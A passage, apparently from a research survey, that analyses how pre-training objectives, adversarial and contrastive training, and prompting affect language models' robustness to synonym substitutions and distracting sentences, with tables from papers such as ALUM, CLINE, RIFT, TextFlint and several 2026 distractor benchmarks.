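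Soft regularisation never uses WordNet, yet it lost only one more answer to synonyms than hard correction did. The numbers are too small for this to count against the overlap as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of hard correction that takes its synonyms from word vectors. Its GLUE average was 80.6, only slightly above the baseline's 80.4. They did not run TextFlint on this version, which would have shown whether the benefit depends on using the same synonym lists in training and testing.

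The distraction result is harder to explain. Soft regularisation pulls together the vectors of words that the model confuses, and a model that has to guess the hidden town in "the bridge at ___" will often name the wrong one. If training then makes the vectors for "Arle" and "Brenk" more alike, the model should be worse at rejecting a distracting sentence about the bridge at Brenk. In the experiment, however, the model got better at rejecting distracting sentences. Either the penalty does something other than what its formula suggests, or the gain has another cause.

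One possible cause is that the new objectives produce models that are better at reading comprehension in general. Among the released pre-trained models, those with higher scores on ordinary SQuAD also retained a larger share of them. Hard correction fits that pattern because it raised the ordinary score by 1.9 points, but soft regularisation doesn't, because it raised the score by only 0.2 points on the full set and had the lowest score on the sample.

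The experiment also has no control that runs hard correction with random synonym lists. Skipping some hidden words, or relabelling some replaced ones, could act as mild noise that helps a small network regardless of what the words mean.

### Later work on false negatives

No one appears to have published a replication of the robustness results. Research on the underlying problem has moved to next-word prediction, where a model likewise loses credit for predicting "mom" when the text has "mother", as Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to predict a noun's synonyms or broader terms as well as the noun itself. They report greater robustness, but by this they mean that the model performs better on text from a new source, such as news after training on YouTube comments. They also report better results than ordinary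 training on all seven of their benchmarks, but in their own table the highest accuracy on SNLI, 87.2%, belongs to a model with ordinary training.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, add up the probabilities of all the acceptable words:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{w \in T} p(w \mid \text{preceding text}),$$

where $T$ contains the original word and its synonyms in that context. If a model gives "primary" 0.30 and "main" 0.45, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. This goes further than hard correction, because the model earns credit for "main" even when "main" is not its top guess.

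For the missing control, the researchers also trained some models with random words in place of the synonyms. They repeated every training run with three seeds. Real synonyms brought the models' judgements of sentence similarity closer to people's, and the effect grew as the weight on the new loss increased. With random words, the results were best at the lowest weight and got worse as it increased. So a little noise may help, but it doesn't account for the whole gain. The new loss made no difference on tests of common sense.

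*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) filters out synonyms with the wrong sense by having a language model check each candidate in its sentence. For "safety" in a text about sun safety, the model kept three of 43 candidates: "protection", "prevention" and "care". The training then rewards groups of words that share a meaning. Across nine models, this training made suitable synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times as probable as ordinary training on the same text did. It also improved scores on science questions by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

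It is less clear that the synonyms caused the better scores. Zheng and Shani got comparable results on the other tasks when they gave extra weight to the original word alone, with no credit for synonyms. A similar control in the ELECTRA experiment would have helped separate the effect of accepting synonyms from that of changing how much each hidden word counts.

These three papers show that researchers can train a model to spread its predictions over words with the same meaning, with little harm to ordinary performance. Their main evaluations don't include synonym substitution or distracting sentences. Whether such a model would still answer "Maria Voss" after TextFlint changed the passage remains untested.

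## Adversarial and contrastive training before and during fine-tuning

Hard correction and soft regularisation changed how pre-training treats a sensible wrong guess. Other researchers kept the prediction task and also trained the model to respond in nearly the same way to slightly different inputs. In adversarial training, a program searches for changes to the input that make the current model do badly, then trains the model on them. In contrastive training, the model learns to give similar vectors to texts with the same meaning and dissimilar vectors to other texts. Researchers have tried both methods during pre-training, in an extra stage before fine-tuning, and during fine-tuning.

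### Small shifts in the word vectors

No word lies a tenth of the way from "designed" to "planned", but a program can move the vector for "designed" by any amount. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used such shifts in a method called ALUM. Its objective for each text is to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \max_{\delta} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big).$$

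$x$ stands for the word vectors of a text, $y$ for the right answer (in pre-training, the hidden word), $p$ for the probabilities the model gives, and $D$ for the gap between two sets of probabilities, while $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term is the ordinary loss. For the second, training looks for the small shift $\delta$ that most changes the model's prediction, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that change.

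Suppose a model completes "my dog is ___" with probabilities of 0.5 for "hairy", 0.3 for "furry" and 0.2 for everything else, and the worst shift changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. Here it is

$$0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.40} + 0.3 \log \tfrac{0.3}{0.35} + 0.2 \log \tfrac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.02.$$

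With $\alpha$ = 10, the value used in pre-training, this adds about 0.2 to an ordinary loss of 0.69.

The second term compares the model with itself, so it doesn't penalise "furry" as long as the word's probability stays the same. Liu and colleagues preferred this version partly because other words often fit the blank just as well, the same false-negative problem as before. But the ordinary term still penalises "furry". The shifts are at most 0.00001 per coordinate, far too small to turn one word's vector into a synonym's. ALUM therefore makes the model's predictions smoother without showing it any synonyms.

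Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base on Wikipedia in three versions. One had a million ordinary steps and another had 1.6 million. The third had half a million ordinary steps followed by half a million with ALUM, which took about as long as the 1.6 million. They then fine-tuned all three in the ordinary way and tested them on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The scores are F1:

| Pre-training | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | Retained share, AddSent |
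|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 64.8 | 54.0 | 61% |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 63% |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 67% |

ALUM trains on tiny shifts in existing words, whereas AddSent adds a sentence, so the model can't have learned to recognise the test. On AddSent, ALUM beat the longer-trained BERT, which is the fair baseline, by 4.2 points of F1 and 4.5 of EM. With 1,000 questions, the EM gap is about twice its standard error. ALUM also raised the score on ordinary questions, so it may simply have improved reading comprehension in general, which tends to make models harder to distract.

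Another 100,000 steps of pre-training with ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's F1 from 72.3 to 75.5 on AddSent and from 79.3 to 81.4 on AddOneSent. The ALUM paper labels these figures EM and a lower set F1, but F1 can't be lower than EM, so the columns are presumably swapped. More pre-training without ALUM didn't improve RoBERTa on MNLI or on film-review sentiment. The paper gives no AddSent score for that control, and none of its robustness tests uses synonym substitution.

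### Synonyms pulled together and antonyms pushed apart

In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base for another 30,000 steps on books and Wikipedia, with two altered copies of every text. In one copy, a program replaced about 40% of the tokens with synonyms, broader terms or other forms of the same word. In the other, it replaced about 20% with antonyms or random words. For "Maria Voss designed the bridge", the first copy might replace "designed" with "planned" and the second with "demolished".

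If $h$, $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the model's vectors for the original, the synonym copy and the antonym copy, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{h \cdot h^{+}}}{e^{h \cdot h^{+}} + e^{h \cdot h^{-}}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when both copies are equally close to the original, and it falls to 0.31 when the products are 2 for the synonym copy and 1 for the antonym copy.

CLINE also keeps the masked objective and adds replaced-token detection on both copies, so the model must flag "planned" as well as "demolished". Hard correction, by contrast, taught ELECTRA to accept "main" in place of "primary". A CLINE model must detect a synonym replacement and still give the sentence nearly the same vector.

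The robustness test used a ready-made set of TextFooler texts. Both the test and CLINE's training swap words, but TextFooler finds replacements with word vectors, while CLINE uses WordNet. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7% on IMDB, from 91.9% to 92.3% on AG News, from 79.7% to 80.4% on MR and from 55.1% to 55.4% on SNLI. These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues did not compare them with the effect of 30,000 more steps of ordinary training. The test was also far milder than a live TextFooler attack.

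CLINE improved results more on contrast sets, which contain texts edited slightly so that the right answer changes. The strictest score counts an item only if the model gets both the original and the edited version right. This score rose from 65.0 to 72.2 on PERSPECTRUM, where the model decides whether a statement supports a claim, and from 43.9 to 47.8 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. For both models, Wang and colleagues used the contrast sets themselves to choose the best of five learning rates, so all these scores are probably somewhat too high.

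Replacing the antonym copies with random other sentences lowered the scores to 65.9 and 44.5, close to plain RoBERTa's. Most of the improvement on contrast sets therefore came from the antonyms. CLINE seems to have made the model less overstable, with little effect on its sensitivity to synonyms.

### A contrastive stage before fine-tuning

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, criticised ready-made test sets as too easy and ran live attacks. They took a pre-trained BERT and gave it an extra stage on the task's texts without their labels. An attack makes an altered copy of each text:

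1. It finds the word with the most influence on the contrastive loss.
2. BERT proposes replacements, and a filter removes those whose word vectors are too far from the original's.
3. The attack inserts the replacement that moves the text's vector furthest in the direction that raises the loss, then starts again with another word.

The model learns to match each copy to its original among thousands of other texts. Ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning follows. The table gives the percentage of TextFooler attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

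| Training | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6 | 94.3 | 99.0 |
| Contrastive stage, then ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 25.1 | 52.4 | 75.3 |
| Contrastive stage, then adversarial fine-tuning | 23.5 | 50.1 | 74.4 |

The contrastive stage alone lowered the attack success rate by 6 to 11 points. Adversarial fine-tuning alone lowered it by 24 to 63 points, and adding the contrastive stage lowered it by only another point or two. Both kinds of training used an attack much like TextFooler, with the same type of word vectors.

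The benefit also depended on the texts used in the contrastive stage. When Meng and colleagues used DBpedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts, TextFooler succeeded on 95.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 87.8% when they used the reviews themselves. A general pre-training collection might therefore help less than the main results suggest. Meng and colleagues expect a much larger collection to do better but lacked the computing power to try one.

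### Altered words or altered vectors

ALUM shifts vectors, while Meng and colleagues swap words. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, using a small BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They also tried "pre-training data augmentation", which adds altered copies to the labelled data before fine-tuning and does not change the language model's pre-training.

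The table shows one method that adds copies, the word-swapping method that did best on IMDB, and both methods that shift vectors. The success rates are averages over four live word-swap attacks:

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Ordinary accuracy, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 62.0% | 63.8% | 93.5% | 79 |
| Copies translated to another language and back | 56.5% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 211 |
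| Words swapped by an attack | 57.2% | 49.2% | 92.7% | 1,494 |
| Vectors shifted, compared with the right label | 60.5% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 158 |
| Vectors shifted, compared with the model's own prediction | 61.5% | 71.4% | 93.2% | 163 |

In experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, back-translation did better on IMDB than training on swapped words, in a seventh of the time, and about as well on MR, even though it resembles the attacks less. These results don't fully support their conclusion that training on swapped words is indispensable.

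The method in the last row uses the same kind of penalty as ALUM, and on IMDB it made the model easier to attack than ordinary fine-tuning did. ALUM's better AddSent scores therefore don't give us reason to expect better scores against synonyms. The two experiments differ in training stage, model size and task, so they don't show that the penalty itself makes models more robust to distracting sentences and less robust to synonyms.

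Ready-made tests can also make vector shifts look more effective than they are. In the CLINE paper, FreeLB, a related method, raised BERT's accuracy from 68.4% to 75.9% on MR texts that TextFooler had altered in advance. But in Altinisik and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of vector shift raised the success rate of live TextFooler attacks on MR from 82% to about 88%.

### What a model forgets during fine-tuning

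Adversarial fine-tuning helps against word swaps, but Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that it also makes a model forget general features of language learned in pre-training, some of which should help it cope with unfamiliar wording. Fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the weights away from their pre-trained values. The researchers argue that adversarial fine-tuning moves them further because the altered texts are unlike the pre-training data and training takes several times as many steps.

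As evidence of forgetting, Dong and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their pre-trained values. The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning and ended up larger when they emphasized robustness more. This is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it, since weights can change a lot without the model losing a useful feature. Dong and colleagues themselves call this distance an imperfect guide to what a model does.

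Their remedy, RIFT, keeps an unchanged copy of the pre-trained model. It tries to increase the mutual information between the two models' outputs, meaning how much one output reveals about the other. In practice, the program takes $N$ texts with the same label. The unchanged model reads each original text and produces $t_i$, and the model in training reads the altered version and produces $s_i$. A small network $f$ scores how well two outputs match. Leaving out a constant, the extra loss is

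$$L_{\text{info}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{f(s_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(s_i,\,t_j)}}.$$

With four positive reviews, random guessing gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39. If the correct match gets a probability of 0.7 each time, the loss is 0.36. To reach the lower loss, the model has to keep details that distinguish one positive review from another, even after an attacker has changed some words.

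The texts share a label because a classifier has to group positive reviews together and keep them apart from negative ones. Matching across labels would work against this by pushing all the reviews apart. When Dong and colleagues tried it, accuracy under attack was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower.

They tested RIFT against the genetic attack and PWWS. These are the accuracies under PWWS:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
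|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 40.7% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 45.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 20.4% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

RIFT beat adversarial fine-tuning by 0.9 to 3.2 points in all eight comparisons across both attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning had already added 18 to 60 points. If RIFT works by preventing forgetting, forgetting explains only a small part of the remaining weakness. The attacks also used the same lists of replacements as the training, so the test resembled the training very closely.

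This robustness came with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered text. BERT scored 78.3% on unaltered IMDB reviews with RIFT, compared with 93.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives two figures for adversarial fine-tuning without RIFT, 74.6% and 78.1%. The first is doubtful because it is lower than the 74.8% the same model scored under the genetic attack, although that attack used a sample of 1,000 reviews. If the second is right, RIFT recovered only 0.2 points of the lost accuracy.

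Meng and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning lowered their model's IMDB score by only 0.3 points, but PWWS attacks still succeeded against it 79% of the time. PWWS used a different pool of replacement words in that experiment, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Some defences avoid most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary texts by treating suspicious texts separately. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, first fine-tuned BERT on TextFooler examples prepared in advance, which raised its accuracy under TextFooler on MR from 16.9% to 34.6%. A version that also detects altered texts and replaces some of their words with random common synonyms reached 66.0%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. Training and testing used the same attack here too. Much of the extra protection probably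 comes from changing the input, so the 66.0% is a poor measure of how well the model handles synonyms by itself.

### Training readers on varied distractors

In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020; a different group from ALUM's developers) trained reading comprehension models against distracting text. Retraining on AddSent had taught BiDAF little beyond patterns specific to AddSent, so they used the model being trained to determine what each distractor should look like.

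Their program inserts ten positions at a random place between sentences and fills each with a weighted mixture of word vectors. It adjusts the weights until the model predicts an answer inside the inserted text and assigns the correct answer a low probability. For variety, it sometimes pushes the text to be more like the question and sometimes less like it. It then replaces each mixture with its most heavily weighted word. One result was "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt". The researchers retrained the model with these distractors and repeated the process up to five times, using 5% of the training data each time.

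They compared this with training on AddSentDiverse. Besides AddSent and AddAny, they used a version of AddAny with a wider vocabulary, a test that inserts a copy of the answer sentence with the answer removed, and one that inserts a negative statement about a fake answer. The F1 scores for BERT-base were:

| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | Wider AddAny | Answer removed | Negative statement |
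|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Generated distractors | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Training on the generated distractors, which are strings of unrelated words like AddAny's, added 36 points on AddAny but only 7 on AddSent. Training on AddSentDiverse added 30 points on AddSent, which uses the same rules for altering the question. It did just as well on AddAny, probably because AddAny's strings also contain many of the question's words.

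Liu and colleagues consider their method more general because it raised scores on the last three tests by an average of 4.7 points across four models, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. For BERT-base, most of the difference comes from the wider AddAny test, which again uses strings of words. When the distractor was the answer sentence without its answer, the two methods tied on BERT-base and were within a point of each other on BERT-large and Baidu's ERNIE 2.0. Combining them gave BERT-base the best average and barely lowered its score on ordinary questions.

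The ordinary BERT-base in the first row scored 49.9 on AddSent, while the one in the ALUM experiment scored 54.0. The two differ in pre-training data and fine-tuning code. Even so, ordinary versions of the same network can apparently differ by as much as ALUM gained over its longer-trained baseline, so repeated pre-training runs are needed to confirm the ALUM result.

### From synonyms to distractors

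The main robustness tests in these studies cover word swaps or distracting sentences, but not both on the same model. The nearest thing to a direct test of whether gains against synonyms carry over is the pilot experiment in the CLINE paper. It compared models with and without FreeLB on TextFooler texts, whose labels should stay the same, and on contrast sets, whose labels change:

| Model and dataset | TextFooler texts | Contrast set |
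|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

Training the models to keep their answers when words are replaced with synonyms also made them slightly more likely to keep an answer that should have changed. Scores on the contrast sets fell only slightly, but they fell in all four comparisons. A model that overlooks edits that should change its answer may also overlook the difference between Arle and Brenk, so training against synonyms could leave it as easy to distract as before, or easier. This evidence is only indirect, because contrast sets don't add a competing answer.

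Training against distractors may carry over better, since AddSentDiverse training also helped Maharana and Bansal's RoBERTa with synonyms.

Training reading comprehension models on passages with substituted words may do little to protect them, even against the same kind of substitution. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) replaced 25% of the words in SQuAD passages with their nearest GloVe neighbours, leaving the answers unchanged. They trained and tested BERT and a version of BiDAF on passages altered this way. Neither model did statistically significantly better than one trained on clean passages. Wu and colleagues suspect that their changes were too mild to matter. The субstitutions were also poor. One changed "forces" to "troops" in a physics passage, and only 65 of 100 sampled passages kept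 their meaning.

### Matched masked and next-word models

None of these experiments compares masked with next-word pre-training. Weller and colleagues compare their matched pairs, called the Ettin suite, on classification, retrieval and text generation, and add a case study of gender bias. Those results don't show which model in a pair is easier to fool with synonyms or distracting sentences. On ordinary text, the masked models' advantage is large enough that a 400-million-parameter masked model beats a billion-parameter next-word model on MNLI.

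The model suite from Weller and colleagues could help show when in pre-training the weakness to distractors appears. They saved each model every 8.5 billion tokens, 236 times in all, and published the order of the training data. A tester could fine-tune a series of these saved versions on SQuAD and see whether resistance to distractors improves along with the ordinary score.

In each pair, only the masked model can use later words. Training one network with both objectives in turn, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did, removes that difference. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) starts from ModernBERT, a masked model, and compares further masked training with a phase of next-word prediction followed by a return to masked training. Both resulting models read in both directions, so if they scored differently on SwapSyn or AddSentDiverse after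 the same fine-tuning, the next-word phase would be the likely cause.

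## Tests of models that answer from a prompt

The reading comprehension models in the earlier experiments were all trained on SQuAD or a similar dataset before researchers added synonyms or distracting sentences. A prompted model skips this training, so its weights don't change. It writes an answer from an input that contains an instruction, the passage, the question and sometimes a few solved examples.

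A model that answers from a prompt may never have been trained on SQuAD's training questions, which reward matching words, so one likely cause of distraction may be absent. But the model's score also depends on how the tester words the prompt and what form the answer takes.

### How the form of an answer changes the score

A chat model asked who designed the bridge at Arle may reply "Maria Voss designed the bridge at Arle". If the reference answer is "Maria Voss", the reply is right, but its EM is 0 and its F1 is only 0.5, because four of its six counted words are not in the reference answer (scoring ignores "the").

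Long answers also make the damage from a distractor look smaller. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the original questions and 60% of the altered ones, and its wrong answers score zero. F1 falls from 80 to 60 with short answers, but from 40 to 30 with full sentences like the one above. The absolute drop is half as large with full sentences, although F1 on the altered questions is 75% of the original score in both cases.

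### GPT-3.5 on TextFlint's tests

Chen and colleagues ran 66 TextFlint transformations on text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. For each dataset they collected many prompts, kept the three that worked best and averaged the results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, added others, including the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD 1.1 before and after AddSentDiverse, with the retained share in brackets:

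| Model, oldest first | No example in the prompt | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 73.4 → 51.6 (70%) | 85.0 → 67.7 (80%) | 85.4 → 65.9 (77%) |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 → 55.7 (71%) | 58.8 → 47.4 (81%) | 82.7 → 62.0 (75%) |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 → 55.6 (83%) | 88.2 → 70.8 (80%) | 89.6 → 68.0 (76%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.3 → 37.3 (68%) | 80.3 → 58.4 (73%) | 80.7 → 58.0 (72%) |

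Without a solved example, text-davinci-003's scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points across the three prompts. With the best prompt, it scored 78.2 on the original questions, 11 points above the average. Adding one solved example reduced the standard deviation to between 1 and 2 points, and this seems to be mostly because the example showed the model how short an answer should be. However, text-davinci-002's scores still varied by about 20 points with one example.

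The 11-point fall without examples could be real despite the 10-point spread between prompts, because each prompt was used on both the original and the altered passages, and a prompt that lowers one score probably lowers the other. The spread does make the absolute scores a poor guide to how models would score with an untried prompt, particularly as Chen and colleagues had already discarded the weaker prompts.

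With one example in the prompt, text-davinci-003 retained 78% of its EM, which fell from 74.5 to 57.9. LUKE retained 58%, the most of any fine-tuned model on this test. Its EM was 16 points higher than text-davinci-003's before the change and five points lower after it. When TextFlint reworded the sentence containing the answer, text-davinci-003 retained 95% of its EM, compared with 78% to 85% for the fine-tuned models.

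These results can't show whether next-word prediction is responsible, because GPT-3.5 also differs from LUKE in size and training data, and OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions.

Later GPT-3.5 models were no more robust than earlier ones. On this test, gpt-3.5-turbo retained less of its score than text-davinci-003, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. Ye and colleagues also found no significant change in robustness on reading comprehension from one generation to the next. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo had a low F1 of 55.3, partly because it answered in full sentences.

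The advantage over fine-tuned models also disappeared on MultiNLI. With one example in the prompt, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 73.1% to 41.1%. The model kept a fifth of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 43% for BERT.

Chen and colleagues' natural language inference tests used added sentences, changed numbers and antonyms, but not synonyms. Their closest test to a synonym swap used a masked language model to replace words in SQuAD questions, which sometimes changed the questions' meaning. With one example in the prompt, text-davinci-003's F1 fell from 88.1 to 78.3 on this test.

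The antonym results show how a prompted model's tendency to give one label can distort its score. With one example in the prompt, text-davinci-001's score on MultiNLI fell from 98.2% to 4.4%. A model that gave nearly every pair the same label would show this drop if the antonyms changed the right label of every pair. On film reviews, text-davinci-003 sometimes answered "neutral" although the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". It did so more often with more examples, and its accuracy fell from about 92% with one example to 86% with three.

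### Has the model already seen the test?

SQuAD's questions and answers have been public since 2016, and its passages come from Wikipedia. A large model's training data may include the passages, the questions or both. Developers may also have used SQuAD when training the model to follow instructions, in which case it could have learned the same shortcuts as a fine-tuned model. Ye and colleagues could not tell from OpenAI's documentation which tasks the company had used.

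Remembered answers could make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose it remembers the answers to 30% of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it is right 80% of the time without a distractor and 40% with one. Its overall scores are

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58.$$

The retained share is 67%, but 50% on the questions the model has to read the passage to answer. The retained share can also be too low. If the model recognises a question only when the passage is unchanged, the distractor also removes the benefit of memory, so the altered score is 0.40 and the retained share is 47%.

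We can't correct the GPT-3.5 scores without knowing which of these happens more. The scores accurately show how often the models answered correctly, but are a doubtful measure of how well they read. TextFlint's developers also published their altered datasets in 2021, so later models could have trained on those too.

One check is to ask the questions without the passage. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 144 questions about facts that change. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% when it could search the web. A question that a model answers correctly from memory is a poor test of reading, but the correct answer does not prove that the model saw the test, since it may have learned the fact elsewhere.

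Another remedy is to write new questions. A passage about an invented town such as Arle can't be in the training data until someone publishes it. In mathematics, researchers can change the names and numbers in an old problem and calculate the new answer.

### Irrelevant details in mathematics and logic

Consider this invented problem:

> The ferry at Arle carries 12 people on each crossing and makes 5 crossings a day. Three of its seats are blue. How many people can it carry in a day?

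The answer is 60. A model that subtracts the three blue seats gets 45. The added sentence contains a number that the model might use, but not a wrong answer like those in AddSentDiverse's distractors.

Two earlier datasets made this kind of test well known, though the results below are for models that are no longer current. GSM-IC (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) reports that one such sentence could make models fail problems they had previously solved. GSM-Symbolic (2024) generated problems from templates with new names and numbers. Adding a clause with no effect on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026).

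Later tests vary the number of distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that errors grow roughly as a power of that number:

$$\text{error} \propto m^{k},$$

where $m$ is the number of distractors and $k$ is larger for problems that need more steps. If $k$ were 0.5, four times as many distractors would double the error. If $k$ were 1, they would quadruple it.

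Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally lose less accuracy to distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to problems in Bangla. Standard models lost up to 40.7 points, and a small Qwen 2.5 model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as much text per problem. The most harmful distractors gave quantities that belonged to a related person or thing, much as AddSent gives the designer of a related bridge. Another Bangla test, *BanglaMATH* (2025), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% when problems contained two irrelevant details. These losses may be smaller in English.

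*QMFOL* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison, because it tested GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The problems ask for a logical conclusion from a set of rules, and the testers added up to 20 rules that play no part in it:

| Model | Accuracy, no added rules | Accuracy, 20 added rules | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% | 98% |
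| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99% |

Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 576, so GPT-5.4 lost a net 77 correct answers without reasoning and 10 with it. Both rows are labelled GPT-5.4, so a large part of its weakness to irrelevant rules evidently depends on how much reasoning it does before answering, and not only on how OpenAI pre-trained it.

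Irrelevant text can make even reasoning models less accurate. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Two reasoning models, phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss-20b, made no mistakes even with 128 rules. A third, DeepSeek-R1-14B, fell to 65% accuracy with 64, while some models without reasoning training stayed highly reliable. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added unnecessary steps to a partly worked solution rather than to the problem. GPT-5.2 scored 99% with and without them, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 96%.

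### Irrelevant text and text that resembles the question

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared three additions to the same questions: a random document, a random chat history, and a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows results for MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several documents, and for the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition:

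| Test | Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Resembles the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| MuSiQue | DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue | gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| AIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| AIME | gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

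Random text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue by only two or three points, while text that resembled the question lowered it by 50. The kind of text made much less difference for the other two models. On the AIME, only DeepSeek-R1 did far worse with text that resembled the question. The AIME has just 30 problems, so the smaller differences there mean little.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is based on the harmonic mean of 11 test scores. A single score near zero can pull this mean down sharply, and the model's score on one test of using software tools fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall score falls by about 45%.

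Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy under distraction declined as models wrote longer chains of reasoning. This does not contradict the GPT-5.4 result, because longer reasoning may not be the cause of the decline. A model probably writes more when a problem is hard or when it has already made a mistake.

### A true statement about the wrong place

A distractor can be a true statement about another bridge or a false one about the bridge at Arle. AddSentDiverse is meant to produce the first kind, but TextFlint's program sometimes produces the second.

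Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions for *MisleadQA*, each with three short statements: one with the right answer, one that is true of a different person, thing, time or place, and one that is false. The last two supported the same wrong answer. Each question had five options, one of which was that the information was insufficient.

They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, and turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. For each model, they counted only questions that it answered correctly with no statement at all. The table shows how often the models switched to the supported wrong answer:

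| Statements in the prompt | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True of something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Right answer, and true of something else | 0.9% |
| Right answer, and false | 21.0% |

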